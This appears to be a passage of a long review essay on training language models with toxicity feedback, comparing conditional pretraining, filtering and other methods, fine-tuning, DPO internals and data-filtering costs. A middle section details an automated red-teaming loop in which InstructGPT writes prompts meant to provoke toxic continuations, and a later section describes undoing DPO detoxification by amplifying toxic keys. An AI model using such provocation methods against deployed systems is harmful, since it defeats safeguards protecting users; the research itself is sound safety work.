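$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{GPT-3}}, \pi_\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_n)}{\pi_\theta(x_n)}$$

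where $x_n$ is one of the texts, $p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_n)$ is the probability GPT-3 gives it, and $\pi_\theta(x_n)$ is the probability the small model gives it. If the two models always agree, the result is zero. Suppose GPT-3 gives each token a probability of 0.2 and the small model gives it 0.1. Each token then adds log 2, about 0.69, and a text of 64 tokens adds about 44. A lower divergence probably means a more capable model. Korbak and colleagues found that the measure reacted to the worst failures, such as repetitive text and a loss of variety.

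Measuring lost capability by divergence from GPT-3 favours standard pretraining, because GPT-3 was trained that way. The divergence rises when a method changes what a model tends to write about, even if the model is no less capable. It also rises slightly when a model avoids toxicity, because GPT-3 writes some toxic text. If 1% of GPT-3's texts contained insults and a detoxified model made those texts a hundred times less likely, the divergence would rise by less than 0.05.

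On the toxicity task, conditional training had both the lowest toxicity and the lowest divergence of the five methods that use feedback.

The small divergence from GPT-3 is surprising given how strict the good label was. A perfect conditional model would never open a text with a sentence that fails the test. About 95% of web sentences fail it, and most of GPT-3's openings presumably would too, so the divergence would be infinite. The real model must be following the label much more loosely, probably because it cannot predict such tiny differences in score. If so, it learns that insults never follow the good token, but learns little about which harmless sentences do. This would explain how toxicity could fall so far while the model stayed close to GPT-3.

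Filtering had the largest divergence of any method on the study's other two tasks, which were avoiding personal data, such as names and email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the language's official style guide. Its divergence on toxicity was not especially large, and Korbak and colleagues do not explain the difference. One plausible reason for the large divergence on personal data is that the detector counts the names of people, places and organisations, so filtering would remove a lot of news and encyclopaedia text, the kind of text GPT-3 often generates.

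### Reading and classification tests

Korbak and colleagues also ran two standard benchmarks, LAMBADA and GLUE. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which usually requires understanding the whole passage. GLUE is a set of classification tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned each model on eight GLUE tasks, three times per task, and averaged the test scores. These scores measure how useful a model's internal representation of language is, regardless of what the model tends to write.

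| Method | Mean toxicity score | LAMBADA accuracy | GLUE average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard pretraining | 0.0141 | Baseline | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 0.0011 | Slightly above baseline | 71.4 |
| Document filtering | Second lowest | Below baseline | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood training | Well below standard | Very low | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Slightly below standard | Below baseline | 66.0 |
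| Reward-weighted regression | Slightly below standard | Below baseline | 58.2 |

For comparison, a model with no pretraining at all scored 53.4 on GLUE, and OpenAI's own GPT-2 small scored 76.0.

Conditional training may have slightly lowered performance on GLUE. Its average score is 0.7 points below that of standard pretraining, about as much as scores varied between repeats of the fine-tuning. The gap is clearer on two of the eight tasks. The conditional model scored 77.5 against 79.6 at recognising paraphrases, and 76.2 against 77.9 on MNLI, the largest test of whether one sentence follows from another. The team chose the fine-tuning settings using the standard model and reused them for the others, which may account for part of the gap.

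On the toxicity task, only conditional training and filtering match standard pretraining on GLUE, although Korbak and colleagues write in their forum post that most of the methods do.

The poor results of the two reward-weighted methods may have more to do with the training settings than with the weighting. The conditional model's card on Hugging Face, *hungry_saha*, lists 50,354 training steps with a batch size of 64, meaning that each adjustment to the model's parameters used 64 passages. The reward-weighted models used a batch size of 1,024, so the same amount of text allowed only about 3,150 adjustments. On the personal-data task, both methods used a batch size of 64 and did much better on GLUE, where reward weighting scored 70.1 and advantage weighting 72.7, against 72.1 for standard pretraining.

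On HumanEval, which tests whether models can write working Python programs, filtering and the two reward-weighted methods matched or beat conditional training. Filtering was the only method to match standard pretraining when models had 100 attempts at each problem.

The team chose benchmarks on which a 124-million-parameter model could do reasonably well, so the benchmarks could not detect damage to skills that such a small model lacks, such as multi-step problem solving.

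### Variety and repetition

Korbak and colleagues measured variety by how evenly a model spread its word choices over 2,048 samples, and repetition by how few different words appeared within a single sample. No method had a severe effect on either. Conditional training reduced variety, and filtering reduced it less, but neither made samples much more repetitive. The other three methods kept about as much variety as standard pretraining, but their samples were slightly more repetitive.

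A model that imitates only part of the web unavoidably loses some variety. But if insults make up about 1% of the standard model's output, removing them should barely affect the range of words, so the good token probably also changed the output's topics or style.

### Prompts chosen to cause toxic text

Unprompted samples show how a model writes when nobody is trying to provoke it. To test the opposite case, the team automated a search for prompts that lead to toxic text. The adversary was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The search started from a set of especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and repeated three steps:

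1. The model under attack writes 512 continuations of each new prompt. Their average toxicity becomes the prompt's score.
2. The program draws four prompts at random, with a strong preference for high scores.
3. InstructGPT receives these four as examples, with an instruction to write unfinished sentences that are likely to end offensively. Its 20 new outputs join the pool.

The team ran the search for ten rounds and repeated it ten times for each model. They judged each model mainly by the average score of all the prompts in the final pool.

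Every method that used feedback resisted the search better than standard pretraining. Unlikelihood training was the most resistant by a wide margin, followed by conditional training and filtering. The conditional model's average score after ten rounds was still much lower than the standard model's after one round. The single most effective prompts averaged 0.96 against the standard model, 0.16 against the conditional model and 0.008 against the unlikelihood model.

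A score of 0.16 is about 145 times the conditional model's score without a prompt. If Detoxify's scores roughly match the probability that a text is toxic, about one continuation in six was toxic. For every method, the average score was still rising after ten rounds, so a longer search would probably have found worse prompts. Korbak and colleagues conclude that none of these models is completely safe.

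The search was also weaker against the more resistant models. It chose prompts as examples with probability proportional to exp(*u*/0.1), where *u* is the prompt's score. Against the standard model, a prompt with a score of 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 0.1. Against the unlikelihood model, where no score exceeded 0.008, the best prompt was at most 8% more likely to be chosen than the worst, so InstructGPT was working from examples chosen almost at random. The team had also tuned the search to be as effective as possible against the standard model.

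However, a weak search cannot fully explain the unlikelihood model's resistance, because the model did equally well on a fixed set of difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The model may also make poor use of its context, which would explain both its resistance and its very low LAMBADA accuracy. LAMBADA requires a model to use the passage it has just read, and a hostile prompt works only if the model continues in the same tone.

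The personal-data task fits this explanation, because the model trained with unlikelihood kept its LAMBADA accuracy there and was the easiest to provoke, even easier than the standard model. Two tasks are not much evidence, and Korbak and colleagues do not offer this explanation. Still, resistance that comes with such a loss of accuracy is a poor reason to choose unlikelihood training.

### One classifier for training and grading

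Detoxify scored both the training text and the models' output, so insults it cannot detect go uncounted, including those in responses to hostile prompts. The study reports no human ratings of the output and no scores from a second toxicity classifier, which could reveal these insults.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 2% of the standard model's samples are toxic and Detoxify detects 70% of them, giving a measured rate of 1.4%. If a method makes the detected kind thirteen times rarer and has no effect on the rest, the measured rate falls to about 0.11%. The true rate falls less than threefold, to about 0.71%, because the undetected 0.6% remains.

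Detoxify also distorts the result by wrongly flagging friendly swearing as toxic. A model that stops generating such swearing gets a better score without being any less offensive, which may account for part of the measured drop.

The example is probably too pessimistic about conditional training. A veiled insult might score only 0.01, far too low to count as toxic in the evaluation. But that is still about eighteen times the threshold for the good token, so the sentence gets the bad token. This gives conditional training a chance to remove insults to which Detoxify gives very low scores. Reward-weighted regression would barely affect the same sentence, which would keep 99% of its weight.

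Human ratings would show how much of the drop readers would notice. The ratings in Welbl and colleagues' study make it unlikely that the result is purely an artefact of the classifier. But that study used different models and a different classifier, so its ratings cannot show whether people would also see a thirteenfold drop.

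## Does pretraining with preferences beat fine-tuning with the same feedback?

In their 2023 comparison, Korbak and colleagues found that models trained with toxicity feedback from the start wrote less toxic text than models that received it only in the last half or last tenth of training. However, the models trained with feedback from the start also received two to ten times as much of it, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from starting early and how much came from having more feedback. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning, a common way to fine-tune chat assistants.

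### Switching the feedback on late

The team took saved copies of the standard model from halfway and 90% of the way through its training, and continued training each copy with all five feedback objectives.

| Run | Tokens without feedback | Tokens with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional pretraining | 0 | 3.32 billion |
| Fine-tuning from halfway | 1.66 billion | 1.66 billion |
| Fine-tuning from 90% | 2.97 billion | about 0.3 billion |

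The fine-tuning text came from the same corpus, in the same order and batches as in pretraining. This makes the design closer to pretraining with feedback added late than to ordinary fine-tuning, in which a developer writes or selects a small set of good examples. Korbak and colleagues describe it as a way to interpolate between the two.

They retuned the learning rate and batch size for each objective. As is standard in fine-tuning, they also restarted the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of adjustments to the model at each stage of a run.

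Conditional training needed one more step, because the saved copies had not been trained on the control tokens. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The team set the embeddings of the two new tokens to the average of all the others plus a little random noise, which should disturb the model as little as possible.

### Results on toxicity and personal data

On toxicity, no fine-tuned model matched conditional pretraining, and the gap was wider for the model fine-tuned with less feedback. Korbak and colleagues published these scores only as curves, so the size of the effect is clearer from the personal-data task, which uses a detector to count names, addresses and similar items in the output. The detector found 1.3 items per thousand characters with conditional pretraining, 1.8 with fine-tuning from halfway through pretraining, and apparently 2.3 with fine-tuning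 from 90% of the way through.

I say "apparently" because Korbak and colleagues attach the last figure to fine-tuning on 3.3 billion tokens, which is almost certainly a slip for 330 million. The whole training budget was 3.3 billion tokens, and they describe no fine-tuning run that long. They also write in the next sentence that the gap widens as fine-tuning text becomes scarcer, which would be false if the longest run had the worst score. Korbak repeats the figure in his thesis.

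They also write that pretraining with feedback was "two to three times more effective" on this task than fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, although the fine-tuning score of 0.0023 is only 1.8 times the pretraining score of 0.0013. The claim could still be true of the reduction from the standard model's score, but only if that score was between 0.0028 and 0.0033.

The team also ran their automated search for hostile prompts on the conditional models. The model trained with feedback throughout was always more resistant to these prompts than the one given feedback only in the last 330 million tokens, and usually more resistant than the one given it in the last 1.6 billion. On personal data, the search took ten rounds to push the model trained with feedback throughout to a score that a fine-tuned model reached after one round.

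Korbak and colleagues state the conclusion with varying strength. In one place they write that pretraining with feedback is "always better", and in another that it is equal or better. The most careful wording is in the abstract of Korbak's thesis, where feedback from the start "tends to be more effective" than feedback only during supervised fine-tuning.

### More feedback or earlier feedback?

Korbak and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. In their introduction, they say it is more effective to teach a model good behaviour from the outset than to have it learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it. After the fine-tuning experiments, they conclude that alignment "is closely tied to the quantity of human feedback" a model receives. These explanations lead to different advice, because if the amount of feedback matters rather than its timing, a developer could pretrain as usual and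 fine-tune for longer.

The three personal-data scores are weak evidence that the amount of feedback is not the whole explanation. The score fell by 22% when feedback increased fivefold, from 0.33 to 1.66 billion tokens, and by another 28% when it only doubled, to 3.32 billion. If the score depended only on the amount of feedback and followed the earlier trend, the doubling would have lowered it by about 10%, to 0.0016 instead of 0.0013. But this extrapolates from two points, and the fine-tuned models had other disadvantages that could explain the difference.

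Google's PaLM 2 also got good results with only part of its pretraining text labelled, which suggests that a large amount of labelled text may not be essential if the labels are present during pretraining.

A proper test would keep the amount of training with feedback fixed and vary its timing. Korbak and colleagues ran one such comparison on toxicity. One model had conditional training for the first 1.6 billion tokens and standard training afterwards, and the other reversed the order. They put the curves in an appendix and did not discuss them.

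Even that comparison changes more than the starting point. The model with early labels spends the second half of its training on unlabelled web text, including insults, and is tested straight afterwards. If it did badly, it might have forgotten what the good token means. A more informative experiment would label half of the documents in both runs, with the labelled documents spread evenly through training in one and saved for the end in the other. If the model with evenly spread labels did better, the amount of labelled data could not explain the difference.

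The team call their preferred explanation the "fresh start hypothesis" and concede that they have no strong evidence for it. Their main argument is that large models resist forgetting their training data. But the research behind this argument mostly concerns models that retain old material while learning something new. A model trained to stop writing insults might forget them more readily.

### Handicaps and advantages of the fine-tuned models

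In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, the new control tokens caused a notable drop in both alignment and general ability over the first 100 million tokens of conditional fine-tuning, despite their careful starting values. That is 6% of the longer run but about a third of the shorter one. It left the shorter run perhaps 200 million tokens to make real progress, so part of its poor result may come from the disruption of adding the labels. A developer could avoid this by reserving the two tokens from the start of pretraining, or by using ordinary words as labels.

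The setback cannot explain all of pretraining's advantage, because the other four objectives need no new tokens. Korbak and colleagues also compared each objective in pretraining with the same objective in fine-tuning, and the advantage of pretraining tended to be larger for the objectives that reduced bad output most. Filtering was the second-best method on toxicity, so it probably also worked less well when used only in fine-tuning.

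It is harder to say whether the learning-rate reset favoured pretraining or fine-tuning. For conditional fine-tuning on toxicity, the team restarted the halfway copy at the learning rate they had used to train from scratch. Large adjustments help a model to overwrite earlier behaviour, which should help fine-tuning remove toxicity, but they can also damage what the model has learned about language in general.

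A more serious gap is that the comparison leaves out reinforcement learning. The team tried a version with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, but dropped it because its results were not competitive with those of supervised fine-tuning. One possible reason is that the standard model rarely writes anything toxic without a prompt. Its average score suggests that only about one sample in seventy would be scored as toxic. Hostile prompts would have produced more examples to learn from. The experiments compare using the same objectives during pretraining and during fine-tuning, so a better fine-tuning method might have matched pretraining with preferences.

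The comparison favored fine-tuning in one respect: it gave fine-tuning 50% or 10% of the training budget, whereas Korbak and colleagues cite other projects that used between 0.1% and 1.6%. With a budget of 3.32 billion tokens, those smaller shares would be 3 to 53 million tokens, and a conditional fine-tuning run that short would end before the model recovered from the setback caused by the new tokens.

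A small percentage of pretraining can still be a lot of data, though. A modern model may train on ten trillion tokens, and 0.1% of that is ten billion, three times the total used in these experiments. Ordinary fine-tuning data also has a higher share of relevant examples. At 20 to 25 tokens per sentence, the shorter run contained roughly 13 million labelled sentences, and very few of them can have been insults. A few thousand well-chosen examples might teach a model more about toxicity than millions of web sentences that are nearly all harmless.

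Fine-tuning also makes it easier to revise the feedback later. If developers decide that a classifier is too strict about swearing, they can correct its scores and fine-tune the same base model again. If they had used those scores in pretraining, they would have to pretrain the model again.

Developers can use both methods. Korbak compares alignment methods to the layers of a wedding cake, with pretraining on feedback as a lower layer for fine-tuning to build on. For a developer who will fine-tune anyway, the relevant comparison is between two models that receive identical fine-tuning, one after standard pretraining and one after pretraining with feedback. The 2023 toxicity experiments do not include this comparison. Much of the advantage of pretraining with feedback could disappear after fine-tuning, or it could persist under hostile prompts.

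### What fine-tuning achieves by itself

Earlier experiments show that a modest amount of further training can remove a good deal of toxicity. Gehman and colleagues further trained separate versions of GPT-2 on clean documents, labelled documents and, for comparison, toxic documents. The table gives each model's toxicity probability over 25 attempts.

| Model | No prompt | Toxic prompt | Non-toxic prompt |
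| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Further training with labels | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Further training on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Without a prompt, all 25 texts come from the same distribution, so we can calculate how often a single text is toxic. The rate is about 1.6% for GPT-2, 0.4% after training on non-toxic text, 1.2% after training with labels and 10% after training on toxic text. Fine-tuning on non-toxic text therefore reduced the rate about fourfold. That is less than the thirteenfold drop in mean score from conditional pretraining, but the classifier, model and measure all differ.

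The poor result for labels contrasts with the 2023 study, in which conditional training also worked well for fine-tuning. The amount of text may partly explain this. Half of the 2023 corpus is nearly a million documents, more than six times the 150,000 that Gehman and colleagues used. If GPT-2 needed as long as the 2023 models to adapt to new tokens, 150,000 documents may barely have been enough.

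Gehman and colleagues also tried methods that leave the model's parameters alone and change only how it picks words. Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43. PPLM, which uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes, reached 0.17, compared with 0.23 for further training. But PPLM took 14 seconds per text instead of 0.2, so the team generated only 10 continuations per prompt with it. With 25, its figure would have been higher, possibly as high as 0.37. No method was reliable, since 327 prompts led every model in the study, including the detoxified ones, to write at least one text with a score of 0.9 or more.

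Fine-tuning appears to get harder as models grow. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, tested models from 126 million to 530 billion parameters, the largest about three times the size of GPT-3. Models of different sizes were about equally toxic after pretraining on the same corpus. Further training on non-toxic text then helped the small ones most. Expected maximum toxicity changed as follows, according to Perspective and to human raters:

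| Parameters | Perspective, before and after | Human raters, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 126 million | 0.56 → 0.44 | 0.42 → 0.36 |
| 357 million | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.40 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.44 → 0.38 |
| 8.3 billion | 0.57 → 0.48 | 0.42 → 0.39 |
| 530 billion | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.42 → 0.40 |

Toxicity fell by 21% in the smallest model and 12% in the largest as measured by Perspective's classifier scores, and by 14% and 5% as measured by human ratings. The reduction was smaller in the human ratings at every model size.

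This is probably the best support for the fresh start hypothesis, and Wang and colleagues themselves write of the effort large models need to "unlearn the toxic content seen at pretraining". But their experiments show only that correcting a model after pretraining gets harder as model size increases. They do not include a large model trained with feedback from the start, which might have its own difficulties.

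Wang and colleagues improved fine-tuning by having the model generate its own training text and keeping only the non-toxic part. At every model size, this worked better than fine-tuning on web documents, even with a third less text. For the smallest model, it lowered expected maximum toxicity to 0.39, compared with 0.44 for web documents. One advantage is that the model is trained on the kind of text it actually produces. For the large models, freezing the original parameters and training only small added layers, known as adapters, gave a better trade-off between toxicity and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

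*UniDetox* (2025) takes this idea further by extracting detoxifying text from GPT-2 XL and training other models on it, without adjusting anything for each model. This reduced toxicity in OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B more than the methods it was compared with, so the text's effect does not depend on quirks of GPT-2 XL. Training on ordinary samples from GPT-2 XL also made the other models less toxic. Some of the benefit of fine-tuning on clean text may therefore come from further training on almost any inoffensive text. Without a comparison to ordinary samples, researchers could overestimate how much a toxicity filter helped.

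These methods all train a model to continue text, whereas InstructGPT, the adversary in the 2023 study, was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to follow instructions. When OpenAI introduced it in 2022, the company reported that it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request, the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Post-training had made the model better at doing what users asked, so it reduced toxicity only when they asked for respectful answers.

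### How fine-tuning leaves toxicity in the model

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of a fine-tuned model and found that it retained what it had learned about insults in pretraining. What a model learns about insults in pretraining would matter less if fine-tuning erased it.

They used GPT-2 medium and direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of texts without a separate reward model. Each pair has a prompt *w*, a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$. Training minimises

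$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid w)}\right)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\beta$ is a scaling factor, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models are identical, both fractions equal 1, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the polite continuation twice as likely and the toxic one ten times less likely. With $\beta = 1$, the loss then falls to about 0.05.

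Lee and colleagues made the pairs by using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. GPT-2 wrote the polite continuations normally and the toxic ones with PPLM steering it towards toxicity. They made 24,576 pairs, but about 6,000 were enough for training to converge. They tested the model on 1,199 especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3.

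To find out how this happened, they first had to find where the model stores toxic language. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, and each layer contains 4,096 pairs of vectors, a "key" and a "value". If *x* is the model's internal state at some point in a text, the layer adds the following to it:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4096} m_i \, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

The better the state matches the key $k_i$, the larger the weight $m_i$ on the value $v_i$. The function *f* keeps the weight close to zero when the match is poor. The value makes certain words more likely. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2's internal state, with 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 values closest to the classifier's "toxic" direction. Some of these promoted swearwords, and others promoted words such as "idiots" or "disgrace". Subtracting one of them from the state in the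 last layer lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so these values contribute to toxic output.

DPO barely changed any of the model's parameters, including the toxic values, but the model used those values less often. Small changes across many earlier layers added up to a shift in the model's internal state, which then matched the toxic keys less closely. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic regions.

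They confirmed the explanation by reversing the effect. Of the model's 98,304 key-value pairs, they took the seven whose values were closest to the toxic direction and multiplied their keys by ten, so that the state would match them again. The toxicity score rose back to 0.458, slightly above that of the original model, and perplexity stayed the same.

This fits with other work that Lee and colleagues cite, in which researchers undid a model's alignment with as few as 100 fine-tuning examples. But Lee and colleagues' own reversal requires access to the model's parameters. It makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that a prompt could also push the model's internal state back towards the toxic keys.

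The result may also be specific to methods like DPO. The frozen copy in the formula discourages the model from moving far from where it started, and Lee and colleagues suspect that this is why the changes were so small and widespread. Further training on non-toxic text lacks this restraint and might alter the toxic values themselves. The experiment also covers only one small model from 2019, and the mechanism could be different in today's much larger models, which go through several rounds of post-training.

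These findings support filtering more than conditional training. A model trained on few insults has less to reactivate, whereas conditional training keeps all the insults in the data, and the bad token can prompt the model to produce them without any change to its parameters.

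## What else is lost when toxic documents are removed?

Filtering toxic documents out of a corpus means the model learns fewer insults that could later resurface, but it also removes a lot of harmless text. In experiments with models of about 1.5 billion parameters, the strictest filters roughly halved toxic output but made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, answering questions and recognising toxic language. Prediction worsened more for harmless writing by and about minority groups than for other harmless writing, because toxicity classifiers tend to score it too high. Milder filters did much less damage and still removed a good part of the toxicity.

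### Three filters on one corpus

Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on all of C4 and three more on filtered versions. The three filters deleted every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. The table gives each model's toxicity probability over 25 attempts.

| Filter | Documents kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
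| None | 100% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Above 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Above 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Above 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

The mildest filter deleted 15% of the documents and achieved more than half of the total reduction in every column. The strictest filter achieved the rest by deleting another 63% of the corpus.

Very few of the deleted documents were toxic by the usual standard, a score of 0.5 or more. Only 0.6% of C4 scores that high, so the mildest filter deleted about 24 documents below 0.5 for every one above it, and the strictest about 130. (Content moderators would normally use a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9.) Deleting low-scoring documents still lowered toxicity, perhaps because a long document can contain a few insults and still get a low overall score.

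In text generated without a prompt, the strictest filter cut the rate of toxic texts from about 0.7% to 0.16%, roughly a fourfold reduction. Gehman and colleagues got a similar reduction, from a higher starting rate, by training GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents.

Filtering the output worked better than filtering the corpus. Welbl and colleagues had the standard model generate up to four responses and used a separate classifier to choose a harmless one. This lowered toxicity probability to 0.01 without a prompt, 0.05 after non-toxic prompts and 0.31 after toxic ones. But an output filter has to run every time someone uses the model, and anyone with their own copy can switch it off.

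### The cost in general ability

The team measured the damage by each model's loss on test texts. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, this is

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n} \ln p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability the model gives the text. Lower is better. A loss of 2.30 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of $e^{-2.30}$, or about 0.10.

| Model | Loss on C4 text scored below 0.1 | Loss on C4 text scored 0.5 or more | Loss on Wikipedia | LAMBADA accuracy |
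| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, 1.4 billion | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 50.1% |
| Filter above 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 48.5% |
| Filter above 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 43.9% |
| Filter above 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 34.9% |
| Standard, 417 million | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 | 41.9% |

The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.90 on toxic text, as intended, but also by 0.17 on the cleanest text. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. It did worse than that smaller model on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. One likely reason is that LAMBADA's passages come from novels, which contain a lot of swearing and sex.

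The filtered models had less varied text to learn from. They trained for as many steps as the other models, so shorter training did not put them at a disadvantage. In short samples, human raters found the filtered models' text almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as the standard model's.

### Recognising insults and answering questions

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested a wider range of filters. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of C4 and the Pile. The usual copy of C4 leaves out every document containing a word from a list of obscenities, but their starting copy kept those documents. They filtered with Perspective at thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also tried the word list by itself, and an "inverse" filter that removes the least toxic documents.

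To measure toxic output, they used RealToxicityPrompts and a set of prompts about gender, race and religion. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model to detect toxic or hateful text in three datasets, including ToxiGen. They also fine-tuned each model to answer questions and tested it on about thirty question sets. The table gives average percentage changes relative to the model trained on all of C4.

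| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse, below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
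| Word list | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | not given |

At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier reduced toxic output nearly as much as the word list did, while deleting 14% of the data instead of 21%. Filtering was less effective on the Pile, where a threshold of 0.3 lowered toxic output by 31% and recognition by 2.7%.

Models became clearly worse at recognizing toxic text only under the strictest C4 filter, and most of the loss came from one dataset. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.6% on the last round of DynaHate, which contains examples designed to fool classifiers, but only from 91.1% to 90.2% on ToxiGen. The smaller changes in the table could be chance, since even the unfiltered C4 model's results vary. Longpre and colleagues report them twice, once for each set of filtering experiments, and accuracy on one dataset is 91.2% in one set and 93.1% in the other.

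Question answering shows a steadier decline, though not on every subject:

| Type of question | Above 0.95 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | −1.0 | −2.2 | −2.1 | −4.2 | −3.8 |
| Web | −0.4 | −1.1 | −1.4 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Books | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Biomedical | −0.5 | −3.0 | −2.9 | −3.3 | −2.5 |
| Academic | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
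| Common sense | +1.7 | +2.9 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Deliberately altered questions | +1.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −3.5 |

These questions have nothing to do with toxicity. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have done worse simply because they had less data. But the inverse filter also removed data, and its model got slightly better at answering questions, so it probably matters which documents are removed. In C4, the documents that Perspective rates as highly toxic are about 2.5 times as long as average. They also score higher on an automatic quality classifier, so a toxicity filter deletes a good deal of long, competent prose.

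Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize recognizing toxic text during pretraining, since they can reduce toxic output later by other means. This seems right for a model that will moderate a forum. But for a base model that people will use without post-training, 35% less toxic output seems worth a 2% loss of recognition.

### Why quality filters can raise toxicity

Most developers filter for quality, whether or not they filter for toxicity. A typical quality filter is a classifier that compares each web page with a reference collection, such as Wikipedia and books, and deletes the pages that resemble it least. Longpre and colleagues tested the filter Google used for its PaLM model. This filter scores pages from 0 (high quality) to 1 (low quality).

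| Quality filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse, below 0.5 | 73% | +9.7 | −0.9 | −3.1 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.975 | 91% | +7.3 | −0.1 | +2.5 |
| Above 0.95 | 84% | +10.4 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Above 0.9 | 73% | +11.1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Above 0.7 | 46% | +9.6 | +1.8 | +0.7 |

Quality filtering improved question answering even though it deleted up to 54% of the data. It also increased toxic output, partly because well-written text can still be toxic. Of all the sources in the Pile, books score among the highest for quality and the highest for profanity, toxicity and sexual content. Leaving books out of the Pile reduced toxic output by 6.2%, while leaving out Wikipedia increased it by 4.2%.

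Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, provide more direct evidence. They applied two quality filters to sentences from web pages and counted how many toxic sentences each one kept. A filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of the toxic ones. A filter modelled on pages that Reddit users had recommended kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the toxic ones, so toxic sentences were about a quarter more common after filtering than before.

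This can't be the whole explanation, because the inverse filter, which deletes the best pages, also increased toxic output. Longpre and colleagues say that the quality score alone does not account for the result. Another possibility is that the unfiltered model in this comparison happened to produce unusually little toxic output. It scored 3.4 on the prompts about gender, race and religion, whereas a model trained on the same corpus scored 3.9 in the toxicity experiments. Measured against that second baseline, the increases from quality filtering shrink from 7–11% to 3–6%.

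### How classifiers come to penalise dialects and identity terms

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, attribute the problem to two biases in the comments that classifiers learn from. The ratings are biased because crowd workers are often unfamiliar with African-American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and mistake harmless sentences in it for rude ones. The choice of comments is also biased. People direct a lot of abuse at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones, and the classifier learns to treat the words themselves as evidence of toxicity.

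An invented example shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose that 8% of comments are toxic, and that a group's name appears in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of the others. For a classifier that knows nothing else about a comment, the probability that it is toxic given the name is

$$\frac{0.08 \times 0.03}{0.08 \times 0.03 + 0.92 \times 0.005} \approx 0.34$$

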